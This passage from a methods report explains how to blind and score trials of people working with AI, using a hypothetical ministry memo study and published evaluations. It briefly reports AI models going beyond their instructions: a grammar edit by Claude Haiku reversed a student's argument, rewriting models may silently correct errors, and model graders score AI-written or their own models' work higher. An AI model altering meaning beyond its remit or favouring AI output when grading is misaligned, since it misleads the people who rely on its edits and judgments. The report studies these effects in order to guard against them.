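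The comparison also needs a rule about time. METR measured how long tasks took, but some programmers said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had AI. Tasks that took the same time could therefore differ in the work done. The ministry's study fixes the time at 75 minutes and scores quality, so it should collect every memo as it stands when time runs out. If the researchers dropped unfinished memos, and AI helped weaker analysts finish, those analysts' memos would lower the AI arm's average, while memos from similar analysts in the other arm would be excluded.

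Raters can also score intermediate outputs without knowing which arm produced them. At Procter & Gamble, participants wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it. The AI groups' ideas were better on average, but these groups picked their best idea about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. The AI groups' final proposals still scored higher because they had better ideas to choose from. Scoring only the final proposals would have hidden that the AI groups picked their best idea less often.

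### Rubrics, preferences and objective results

A rubric divides the score into criteria, so researchers can see where an arm gained or lost points and raters can explain a disagreement. Its main weakness is that raters can only reward what somebody thought to include.

In a pairwise comparison, raters see two outputs for the same task and choose the better one, as in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. Many people find this easier than deciding whether a memo deserves a six or a seven, and it avoids differences between strict and lenient raters. But the better output may still be bad, and the share of wins depends on how widely scores vary as well as on the average gap between the arms. Suppose memos with AI average 6.8 and memos without it 6.5, and scores in each arm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A rater who always recognises the better memo would choose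 the AI-assisted one in about 58% of random pairs. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same 0.3-point gap would produce about 66%. Someone who saw only these percentages might think AI had raised the average score more in the second case.

Some results can be scored objectively, such as the number of correct figures in a table, but it is hard to find one that matters. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this trade-off in medicine, where researchers can clearly trace some outcomes to the use of a model, but more important ones, such as deaths, also depend on many other things. The ministry could count the wrong figures in a memo within a day. It would matter far more whether the policy the memo recommended worked, but finding out might take years, and the policy's success would depend on much besides the memo.

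These methods can be combined. For the ministry's memos, scoring the reasoning with a rubric and counting wrong figures separately would probably work best, since the ministry wants to know how large any gain is and where it comes from.

### Whether the score measures what matters

Construct validity is the extent to which the parts of a study match the ideas they are supposed to represent. For a score, this means a higher number reflects more of the quality that matters for the decision. Blinding does not guarantee this, because raters who don't know whether AI assisted can still agree on scores that measure the wrong quality.

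The diagnostic rubric shows how much the allocation of points can matter. Only 4 of its 19 points were for the final diagnosis and next steps, which a patient's treatment depends on. The rest were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. In the workflow trial, total scores did not differ significantly between the two ways of using AI. On those 4 points, however, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second (interval 1.1 to 16). A hospital that cared mainly about treatment decisions could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the total score.

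The Procter & Gamble evaluators also scored several qualities separately. Proposals made with AI scored higher on novelty and business potential, but there was no significant difference in feasibility. Because evaluators scored proposals one at a time, the scores could not reflect that AI-assisted proposals were more alike.

In studies of dangerous misuse, a score can be an even weaker basis for a decision. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they often have to test only one route to a harmful goal because they cannot test them all. AI that does not help people along that route may still help them along another, so a government that reads the result as "no added risk" would be making an assumption about routes nobody tested. The practitioners recommended using several measures, scoring the steps of a complex task separately, and asking experts and decision-makers beforehand how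 well the test task represents the real one.

### A rubric that rewards fluency

Suppose the ministry asks its analysts whether to extend a bus subsidy. The source documents show that passenger numbers rose by 12% in the subsidised towns and by 11% in similar towns without the subsidy. Memo A, written with AI, reads smoothly, reports the 12% rise, recommends extending the subsidy and warns about the cost. Memo B is clumsily written but points out that passenger numbers rose almost as much without the subsidy, and recommends ending it.

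The first version of the rubric offers four points for "clear and convincing reasoning". Memo A sounds convincing, so a rater gives it all four points and gives Memo B two. The ministry then replaces that line with things a rater can check: two points for comparing the towns with and without the subsidy, one for a recommendation that follows from the comparison, and one for naming a risk of the recommendation. Under the new rubric, Memo A earns one point for naming a risk, while Memo B earns three for its comparison and recommendation.

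| Criterion (maximum) | A, first rubric | B, first rubric | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning (4) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Figures match the sources (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Style (2) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The rater could make the first mistake without knowing or guessing that AI had helped with Memo A. As with the disclosure penalty, adding more memos would not fix the error, because AI can make most of the writing in the AI-assisted arm more fluent. The corrected rubric still rewards style, which a minister may reasonably value, but counts it only once. The ministry should also report the style points separately, in case they account for the whole gain.

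More specific criteria may leave an analyst without credit for a good argument that nobody foresaw. Goh and colleagues let their graders agree to accept different correct answers, and they refined the rubric on 65 pilot cases from 13 people outside the main study. The ministry could do the same. It could also include a polished memo with a serious error in its pilot, and revise the rubric further if that memo scores well.

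Grading by checklist can also be too literal. In the study by Wu and colleagues, an automated grader compared each plan with a list of actions that specialists had rated, and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A physician who leaves the obvious unsaid, as colleagues often do, would lose points that a model earns by spelling everything out. The researchers had told both physicians and models to be thorough, but they suspected some physicians still did not consider patient advice and follow-up part of the job.

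## Removing signs of AI use from the outputs

Raters who aren't told which memos had AI help may still work it out from cues in the memos. The table lists the main cues from easiest to hardest to remove, with what the ministry could do about each.

| Cue | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| File metadata and names | A file called "chatbot draft 2" | Strip the metadata and number the files |
| Self-references | "Here is your revised memo" | Search for common phrases, then read each memo's first and last lines |
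| Layout | Bold headings, bullet points, emojis | Give everyone a template, then re-render every memo in it |
| Citation style | Links that include a chatbot's name | Convert to one style, or hide citations and check them separately |
| Length | Twice as many words as the other memos | Set a word range before anyone starts |
| Phrasing | Long, even sentences with no contractions | Have a language model rewrite every memo, then check the meaning |
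| Content | Bus policies from eleven countries, compiled in 75 minutes | Leave it in |

No single cue proves that AI was involved. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) describes a guide by Wikipedia editors, who warn that human writing can show the same signs because the models learned from it. Even a wrong guess can distort a score, since a rater who dislikes AI may mark down an unassisted analyst who has always used a lot of dashes.

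### What simple rules can and can't remove

Researchers should apply every clean-up rule to both arms, even if only one arm seems to need it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a good example. Some of the study's 91,953 AI rewrites of scientific abstracts opened with phrases like "Here is a rewritten version:" or ended with a word count. The researchers ran one program over all the texts to replace special characters and markup with plain equivalents. It changed 46.2% of the AI rewrites but only 17.1% of the human abstracts. Few human raters would notice an unusual subscript character, but a model used as a rater might.

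Rules work less well when a cue can take many forms. *HexEval* (Qu and Lin, 2026) describes a system that scores researchers partly on their papers and is designed to hide who wrote the papers from the scoring model. The system converts each paper to plain text, uses rules to delete names, affiliations, email addresses and funding details, and then has a language model remove any remaining identifying details. In an audit of 100 works, another model looked for explicit signs of who the authors were. The leakage rate was 0.53 after conversion, 0.52 after the rules and 0 after the language model.

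The rules may have deleted more than those figures suggest, because a paper presumably still counted as leaking if a single grant number survived. But one surviving cue can be enough to defeat the blinding. Even if the detector missed nothing, finding no leaks in 100 works is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 3%. The audit looked for authors' names and similar details, not for AI use. Qu and Lin warn that writing style or a distinctive contribution can still identify an author.

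### Citations and length

Citations can reveal which system wrote an answer, but raters may need them to judge it. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, and three general AI models. A custom display gave all the answers the same look, but the researchers worried that physicians might still recognise a system by the sources it cited and how it cited them. They randomly assigned physicians, in a ratio of two to one, to see either the text alone or the text with citations, and made the text-only comparison the primary one.

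In that comparison, OpenEvidence won on accuracy 24.7 percentage points more often than it lost. Results were similar when citations were shown. The study compared AI tools with each other and did not measure how well people work with them. When citations were hidden, physicians still had to rate the quality of each answer's sources but could only go by what the text mentioned. The ministry could avoid this problem by hiding references from its raters and having someone else check them for a separate score.

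Length affects scores even when judges can't use it to infer the source. In the same study, all four systems won more often than they lost on accuracy and completeness when their answer was the longer one. It is best to set the length before the work begins, because anyone who shortens a finished memo has to choose which points to cut. The ministry could ask for 600 to 800 words, if that is what ministers will read. A tight limit may hide that AI lets people cover more in the same time, but this benefit matters little if nobody wants a longer memo.

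### Phrasing

Some of an AI draft's style usually remains after a person edits it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants' edited AI drafts still resembled AI writing and other participants' edited drafts more than they resembled the participant's own unaided writing. A rater who reads sixty memos in a row may therefore notice that many seem to share an author. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) lists measurable signs of this style, including longer and more uniform sentences, fewer contractions and fewer first-person pronouns.

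Expert raters may react to such phrasing more than other raters do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that the higher a passage scored on an AI detector, the less likely readers with graduate training in creative writing were to choose it. Clichés explained about 16% of this effect, which did not appear among general readers. The experts may have disliked the clichés themselves, in which case their lower ratings were a fair judgment of the writing rather than a bias against AI.

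To hide phrasing that could reveal AI use, researchers can have a language model rewrite all the outputs in one style, though the results will probably read like AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives examples of human-written reviews that a leading detector classified as AI-written after a model polished them. This does not matter much for blinding, as long as the outputs from both arms read equally like AI.

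### Content that gives the source away

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues took several of these steps with 32 one-page research proposals, eight by physicists and 24 by AI. All the proposals shared a template and layout, and ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human ones. Four human reviewers still correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 correctly identified all 32.

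The reviewers suspected AI when a proposal looked "too clean", cited nothing or had a timeline in round numbers. They took specific citations and insider jargon as signs of a human author, although they sometimes interpreted the same feature in opposite ways. The two models also identified more concrete parameters in the human proposals. The AI proposals were generated from a single prompt and not edited by a person. A human-AI team's work might be harder to recognise, since the person can add such details.

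The study also found a problem with using models as raters. The human reviewers gave human and AI proposals almost the same average score, about 3.5 out of 5, but both models scored the AI proposals roughly a point higher. The gap remained when a model scored the proposals before guessing who wrote them. Researchers who use a model to score a trial should therefore compare its scores with those of blinded human raters separately for each arm, since good overall agreement could hide a preference for AI writing.

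Rewriting does little to disguise content. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, trained software to tell whether the point made in a sentence of a peer review came from a person, an AI or both. Its score fell from about 90% to about 60% after a model neutralised the style, but guessing among the three answers would get only about a third right. People's points drew on knowledge from outside the paper under review 28.0% of the time, compared with 2.7% for AI. Most AI points were generic to the field or already in the paper.

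*ECHO* (2026) measured how much the style and content of anonymous peer reviews helped link the reviews to the reviewers' own papers. Its results are in bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Heavy AI rewriting reduced the contribution of style from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but reduced that of content only from 1.12 to 1.09.

The ministry should not change the memos' content to hide AI use. If an analyst with AI compares bus policies in eleven countries in 75 minutes, raters may guess that the analyst used AI, but that comparison may also be the AI's main contribution. Deleting it would protect the blinding but remove part of the result. The ministry can instead ask raters to guess which arm each memo came from after they have scored the memos, and report a blinding index, which measures how much better or worse than chance their guesses were.

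### A study that used most of these steps

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas from people and AI. They paid 49 language technology researchers $300 each to write up one idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving computer code. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet then produced an idea on the same topic, so that neither side could score higher by picking more exciting topics.

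The study had three arms with 49 ideas in each: the researchers' ideas, the AI's top-ranked ideas, and AI ideas that the first author, Chenglei Si, picked from everything the AI had generated. Seventeen of Si's choices were also among the AI's top-ranked ideas. The third arm comes closest to a human-AI team, although Si only chose among finished ideas.

People and AI followed the same template, which ran from a problem statement to a fallback plan, and saw the same worked example. A language model then rewrote the ideas in one style. Under its instructions, it could change only wording and formatting, and had to keep citations that named authors but remove numbered ones. It also had to replace any version of Claude with Claude 3.5, and any version of Meta's LLaMA with LLaMA-3. These replacements may have removed a cue to authorship, but they also changed the content. Reviewers might otherwise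 have marked down a plan to test an outdated model.

Si checked every rewritten human idea against the original to make sure the rewrite had kept its content. In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But a small test can easily miss a real ability to tell them apart. If the judges had got 10 out of 20 right, for example, their true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 27% to 73%.

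Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. The table shows the averages.

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty, whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility could be due to chance. The AI ideas that Si chose also had a significantly higher overall score when each review was one data point, but not when each idea was.

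The rewriting was not supposed to add or remove detail, so it left a difference in length. The human ideas averaged 902 words and the AI's own top-ranked ideas 1,186. Reviewers also complained that AI ideas were vague about implementation, and found human ideas better grounded in existing research. They could have used these differences to guess which ideas came from AI, though they were right to mark down vagueness because it is also a real weakness.

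Si, who had expected the AI to win, checked the human ideas and chose the ideas for the third arm. Someone without a stake in the result would have been a better checker. The 49 researchers who wrote the human ideas probably didn't submit their best ones. Of these, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. Si and colleagues planned to have researchers carry out some of the ideas, because an idea can sound novel and still fail.

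### How rewriting can damage the evidence

A model may change what a text says even when asked only to correct its grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the first claim, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped the "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. A rater would reasonably mark down the resulting argument, which the student never made.

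The expert feedback may have encouraged bigger changes than a request for grammar corrections would have, and the models were small. A stronger model with strict instructions would probably do less damage, but researchers still need to check its edits.

Rewriting can also hide mistakes. Suppose a memo says that bus passengers rose from 50,000 to 56,000, "an increase of 21%". The correct figure is 12%, and the model rewriting the memo may fix the error without being asked. The analyst then gets full marks for accuracy. These corrections hide an advantage of AI if unaided memos contain more such errors, or a harm if AI-assisted memos do.

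Rewriting also improves weak prose more than smooth prose. Some of this is intended, since the rewriting is meant to stop style from affecting the score. But a model can turn a list of facts into an argument just by adding "because" and "therefore", and raters would then credit the analyst with reasoning that the model supplied.

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) includes a useful checklist for such edits. The new text must make the same claims with the same strength and scope, and keep the same numbers, citations and evidence. A second checker applies the same checklist without seeing the first one's verdicts. The ministry could use a program to compare the numbers and names in the two versions, then have a person apply the checklist to every memo from both arms. If a passage fails, the checker should restore the original wording, including any mistakes.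 Checkers see the original memos with all their cues, so they should not also be raters.

### When polish is part of what AI contributes

The main objection to heavy rewriting is that it may remove a real benefit of AI. A minister with ten minutes to read a memo benefits from clear prose and a sensible layout, whether or not AI produced them. If the ministry removes differences in clarity and layout before scoring, it may underestimate how much the AI helps.

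Suppose blinded raters give the original memos an average of 6.9 with AI and 6.3 without it. After a model rewrites all of them in one style, the averages are 6.9 and 6.7. If the rewriting changed only the presentation, the advantage splits into two parts:

0.6 (original texts) = 0.2 (content) + 0.4 (presentation)

The ministry should use 0.6 if it wants to know how much better its memos will be when analysts have the AI and ministers read the memos unedited. Reporting only 0.2 would understate the AI's benefit in that case. The ministry should use 0.2 if editors already polish every memo, or if it wants to know whether the AI improves the analysis, since 0.6 would exaggerate the improvement in reasoning.

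The 0.4 is harder to interpret. Part of it may be a real benefit to readers, and part may come from raters mistaking fluent prose for careful thought, as with the memo on bus subsidies. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) calls well-presented work with little substance "polished mediocrity". Raters may also recognise the AI's style in the original memos and mark them down for it, which would make the 0.4 too low.

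Scoring both versions is worthwhile when presentation could change the decision and the ministry cares about both the analysis and the finished memo. Each rater should see only one version of a given memo, and the ministry should decide beforehand which result is the main one. With two raters per version, sixty memos need 240 ratings instead of 120. If that is too expensive, the ministry can score all the originals and rewrite only a random sample from each arm, though a small sample will give only a rough estimate of the effect of presentation.

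For many studies, one version of each output is enough. If the style is the product, as with a speech or a short story, raters should score the original after only light cleaning. Graders who are checking totals against known values don't need a rewritten version. Another option is to score content and writing separately, as Cruces and colleagues did with their business emails. They also gave no writing points to replies under 200 characters that had earned nothing for content, so that a short wrong answer could not score well on neat writing alone. Separate scores do not fully solve the problem, because good prose can still influence a rater's view of the content.

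### Adjusting the scores instead of editing the texts

Researchers can also leave the texts unchanged and adjust statistically for a cue, as Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) did for length in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. They randomly assigned 92 physicians to answer up to five cases about treatment and testing decisions using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. Blinded graders scored the answers and agreed closely, with a κ of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

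Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Their answers also tended to be longer. After seeing the results, the researchers added length to their statistical model, which, leaving out the terms for individual physicians and cases, was roughly:

score = constant + 3.7 × AI + 0.3 × length

Here AI is 1 for physicians with GPT-4 and 0 for the others, and length is in hundreds of characters. Adjusting for length lowered the estimated advantage by 2.8 points, to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7), which implies that answers with GPT-4 were about 900 characters longer. The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* also reports an estimate of 3.3 points after adjusting for both length and the time physicians spent.

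Longer answers had an advantage under this rubric because graders gave points for correct items and took none off for wrong ones, although each question had a maximum score. But some of the extra length was relevant content. The supplement compares a long answer that earned 21 out of 23 points with a short one that earned 8. The long answer gave the patient's stroke risk score and considered whether she wanted the treatment, while the short one mentioned neither. If GPT-4 helps physicians think of such points, adjusting for length removes part of the benefit the trial was meant to measure.

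Adjusting for length can also make the comparison less fair. A physician who writes a long answer without AI may be unusually thorough, while one who writes an equally long answer with GPT-4 may be typical. Comparing answers of the same length then means comparing different kinds of physicians, which random assignment was meant to prevent. So the 3.7 points are not simply the effect of GPT-4 with length removed.

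Editing changes what raters see, so it can stop them from recognising the AI's style. Statistical adjustment happens after raters have formed an opinion of the texts, but it takes little work and, unlike editing, can't delete a mistake or reverse an argument. The ministry could set a word range for the memos and report the unadjusted scores as its main result, with a length-adjusted estimate beside them. It should choose the adjustment before seeing any scores.

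## Running the rating panel and settling disagreements

The ministry now needs consistent, blind scores for the cleaned and numbered memos. Guideline 16 of the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers both consistency and blinding. It recommends using graders who have no other role in the study, holding calibration sessions, watching for drift (graders slowly becoming stricter or more lenient), and calculating how well the graders agree. Inconsistent grading makes a real difference between the arms harder to detect, and it can bias the comparison if it affects one arm more than the other. The 33 guidelines draw on long practice in medicine, psychology and other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether AI trials that follow them produce better evidence.

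### Recruiting and briefing the raters

The best raters for briefing memos are people who read them for a living, and in a ministry those people often know the analysts. A rater who recognises a colleague's favourite phrases may also remember that the colleague was in the AI group. The ministry could borrow raters from another department and ask them to hand back any memo whose author they recognise. It should also exclude the analysts' managers from the panel.

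The ministry has decided to tell raters only that it is comparing several ways of writing memos. Cruces and colleagues told their human graders even less. The two economics students who marked a sample of the Argentine business emails knew that participants had done a task for an experiment, but not that some had an AI assistant or that the study compared two education groups. The researchers warned the students that quality would vary widely and told them not to be suspicious of very good answers or mark them down for looking AI-generated.

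That warning may have helped, but may also have made the students think about AI. Asking readers of stories to judge objectively did not stop them from penalizing AI, so telling raters to ignore their suspicions is probably weak protection. The ministry could use a more neutral version: "Some memos will be much better than others. Score each one only against the rubric."

The briefing should also forbid raters from discussing the memos, running them through an AI detector or asking a chatbot to score them. If a rater uses a chatbot, some of the human panel's scores may come from a model without anyone else knowing. After the study, the ministry should tell the raters what it withheld and why.

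### Practice, order and independence

Before the real scoring, every rater marks the same few practice memos alone. The group then compares scores and works out where raters read the rubric differently. The practice memos should come from outside the study and include some written with AI assistance, so that raters don't set their standards on only one kind of writing. After this the rubric is final. Guideline 18 calls for the same criteria in both arms and no changes during the study. If a change is unavoidable, the researchers should report the results under both versions.

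At fifteen minutes each, sixty memos take a rater fifteen hours, probably spread over several days, so standards may drift. If raters scored all the AI-assisted memos on Monday and the others on Thursday, and became half a point stricter in between, the study would overestimate the effect of AI assistance by half a point. Giving each rater the memos in a different random order spreads the drift over both arms. To measure the drift, the ministry can put copies of two practice memos near the beginning and the end of the pile. A rater who gives the same memo a seven on Monday and a five on Thursday needs another calibration session.

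Pairwise comparisons have a similar problem with position. Suppose raters choose the first memo 60% of the time when two memos are equally good. If the AI-assisted memo always came first, it would win 60% of these comparisons because of its position alone. Showing it first in only half of them would bring its win rate down to 50%.

Raters must also score independently. If the second rater can see that the first gave a memo an eight, the second score will probably move towards eight. The two raters will then seem to agree more closely, although the second score adds less information.

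### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters sort the sixty memos into those ready for the minister and those not ready. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of memos on which they reach the same verdict. But if both raters favor the same verdict, they will agree fairly often by chance.

| | Rater B: ready | Rater B: not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: ready | 36 | 9 |
| Rater A: not ready | 6 | 9 |

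They agree on 45 of the 60 memos, or 75%. Rater A calls 75% of the memos ready and rater B 70%. If they had handed out these verdicts at random, they would both have said "ready" for 52.5% of memos and both "not ready" for 7.5%, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.38

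Kappa in this form suits verdicts such as "ready" and "not ready". It suits scores out of ten less well, because it counts a six against a seven as a disagreement just as serious as a two against a nine. Weighted versions of kappa count larger gaps more heavily, but for numerical scores researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. This is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the memos:

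ICC = V(memos) / [V(memos) + V(raters) + V(error)]

V stands for variance, a measure of spread. V(raters) comes from some raters being stricter than others, and V(error) from everything else, such as a rater's mood or a preference for one kind of argument. If the three variances are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8, the ICC is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5, so half of the variation in single scores is unrelated to memo quality. Some versions of the ICC leave out V(raters), which is reasonable if the same raters score every memo, because a strict rater then lowers both arms' scores equally.

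### What extra raters add

Averaging several scores cancels out part of the raters' error. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

reliability of the average = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *r* = 0.5 and three raters, this is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Two raters would reach 0.67 and five 0.83, so each extra rater adds less than the one before. Guideline 16 gives an ICC above 0.70 as an example of a minimum. A single rater would fall short of that and the average of three would pass, so researchers who report an ICC have to state whether it is for a single rater or for the average.

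More raters per memo make the study more precise, but only up to a point. This example assumes the variances above, thirty memos per arm, and raters picked at random from a large pool. The standard error of the difference between the arms is then 0.37 points with one rater per memo and 0.30 with three. Even with perfect raters it would be 0.26, because some analysts write better memos than others and each arm has only thirty analysts. The ministry could also reach 0.26 by recruiting 120 analysts and having one rater score each memo. That would take 120 ratings, fewer than the 180 needed for three ratings of each of the original sixty memos, but it would require sixty more analysts.

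The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all three raters give extra credit for fluent prose, they will agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. A high ICC therefore can't show that the rubric is sound or that the blinding worked.

### Settling disagreements blind

In the ministry's design, a senior reviewer decides the score whenever the two raters differ by more than two points. With the variances above, and if scores follow a bell curve, that would happen for roughly one memo in six. The reviewer should score the memo before seeing the raters' scores, and the ministry should decide beforehand whether the new score replaces theirs or is averaged with them.

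Clinical trials often use a committee to judge outcomes. Suppose a trial counts heart attacks among patients who take a new drug and patients who don't. Doctors at each hospital report every suspected heart attack to a coordinator, who collects the hospital notes, heart tracings and blood tests into a file. The coordinator removes the name of the treatment and anything else that would give it away, such as a side effect that only the drug causes. Two specialists read the file separately and apply a written definition of a heart attack. If they disagree, a third specialist decides, or the whole committee discusses the case and votes. If members vote both before and after the discussion, it is easier to see whether one senior person is swaying the rest.

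The weak point is the earlier step of choosing which cases the committee will see. Suppose each arm of a drug trial has 20 real heart attacks, and the hospital doctors know who is taking the drug and believe it works. They report all 20 from the control arm but dismiss five from the drug arm as ordinary chest pain. The blinded committee judges every file correctly and confirms 20 heart attacks in the control arm and 15 in the drug arm. The drug appears to prevent a quarter of heart attacks, though it prevented none, because the doctors' bias affected which cases reached the committee.

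The same can happen with memos. Suppose a project manager who likes the AI tool and knows which memos were AI-assisted asks the reviewer to look again at six of them whose scores seem harsh. The reviewer, who is still blind, raises each score by one point and may be right every time. The average for the 30 AI-assisted memos then rises by 6 / 30 = 0.2 points. The unaided memos probably have about as many harsh scores, but nobody asked the reviewer to look at those again.

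A fixed rule, such as a gap of more than two points, prevents this because nobody chooses the cases. Similarly, the coordinator of a medical trial can search every patient's blood tests for signs of heart damage instead of relying on the doctors' reports. A rule based on disagreement still misses memos on which both raters made the same mistake, such as overlooking a wrong figure in a fluent paragraph. The ministry should therefore also send the reviewer a random sample of memos on which the raters agreed. If the reviewer often disagrees with both raters, the scores they agreed on may be unreliable too.

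When the last dispute is settled, the clerk saves a dated, read-only copy of the scores. By then the ministry must also have decided how to handle missing scores and memos that raters handed back. The clerk reveals which arm each memo came from only after the statistician has run the planned analysis. If somebody finds a scoring error after that, the ministry should report the corrected result beside the original one, since people look harder for errors when they dislike a result.

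### Showing raters information in stages

Raters can be blind to the arm and still be influenced by other information that reaches them too early. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, dealt with this by revealing information to raters one step at a time. Their test has AI models answer 615 questions from business school cases, and another model grades the answers against rubrics based on the instructors' solutions. To find out whether the automated grades were any good, three people with experience of grading business cases worked through seven steps:

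1. Check that the question and the instructor's solution are usable.
2. Write a rubric, without having seen the AI's answer.
3. Read the answer and grade it against that rubric.
4. Look at the automated rubric and say whether it is acceptable.
5. Look at the automated grade and say whether it is acceptable.
6. Compare the two rubrics.
7. Compare the two grades and say which is better.

The order matters because a grader who reads a persuasive answer before writing a rubric may write one that fits it, and a grader who sees an automated grade of 85% before choosing their own may find reasons to agree. All three people graded the same ten answers. The grades they gave before seeing the automated grades had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the automated ones, where 1 would mean the same order from best to worst. Human and automated grades were within ten percentage points of each other 40%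 of the time, but the human graders were that close to one another only 47% of the time. One answer got grades ranging from 0% to 100%, depending on whose rubric the grader used.

When the graders then saw the automated grades and the reasons for them, they called 96% acceptable or mainly acceptable. If Patel and colleagues had asked only that question, the automated grader would have looked much better than the independent grades suggest. Ten answers are too few for precise figures, but the contrast is a good reason to collect independent scores first.

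The ministry's senior reviewer could work the same way, reading the source documents, noting what a good memo must contain, and scoring the disputed memo before reading the two raters' scores and reasons. If the reviewer then changes the score, the ministry should keep both the original and the revised score.

### Using models as raters

Expert panels are slow and expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare AI models' work with that of experienced people on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each grader worked in the relevant occupation, read the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained the ranking. Evaluating each model took nearly 2,000 comparisons, which averaged more than an hour each. The blinding was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style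 of the work, so graders could still notice OpenAI's em dashes, Claude's frequent use of the first person or the occasional appearance of Grok's name in its own work.

The researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. They scored each verdict 1 if the AI's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as 1 minus the gap between two verdicts. Agreement averaged 71% between two experts and 66% between the grader and an expert.

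The five-point difference is larger than it looks, because graders who picked winners at random would agree about half the time. If chance agreement is exactly 50%, kappa, which corrects for it, is 0.42 between two experts and 0.32 between the automated grader and an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa because their verdicts are ordered (loss, tie, win), though a weighted kappa can handle that. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Graders may therefore agree less often on work from today's much better models.

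The automated grader agreed less with the experts when it judged work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to rate their own answers too highly. In a trial of human-AI teams, this bias could inflate the AI arm's scores, because much of the text in that arm may come from a model similar to the grader.

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, reused the 220 tasks with stricter masking. Software extracted the text and page images from each piece of work, removed anything that identified its source, and gave the result to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge, along with the task, the rubric and the source files. The AI's work was shown first in half of the comparisons. Two other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, judged the same pairs, and any two of the three models gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. Human experts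 reviewed 32 of the comparisons blind and agreed with Gemini on 23 (72%) about whether the AI's work was at least as good as the human's. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

Zeinali and colleagues also compared the work of GLM 5.2, an open model, with that of experts who had used AI themselves. The model matched or beat these assisted experts about half as often as it did unassisted ones. This suggests that the assisted experts' work was better, but the two groups were different people, so some of the difference may be due to who they were.

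Models used as graders can agree on an overall ranking and still disagree about individual answers. Patel and colleagues had three models grade the answers of three other models to 615 questions. All three graders ranked the other models in the same order overall, but they gave identical rankings on only 35% of individual questions. Many of these disagreements cancel out over 615 questions, but they would have less chance to cancel out in a trial with sixty memos.

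### Checking a model's marks in a randomized trial

The Argentine experiment used a model rater in a trial of people working with AI. Cruces and colleagues wanted to know whether AI narrows the gap between more and less educated workers. The more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated ones without AI, and 0.14 higher with it.

For each email, the grader, GPT-5-mini, received only the email, the task materials and the rubric. It was instructed to give no points for anything the email did not state. It made only small decisions, such as whether a proposed action addressed the root cause of the problem. Ordinary code then added up the points, counting only the best action and giving no points for the solution if no action addressed the root cause. Calculating the scores in code makes them easier to check.

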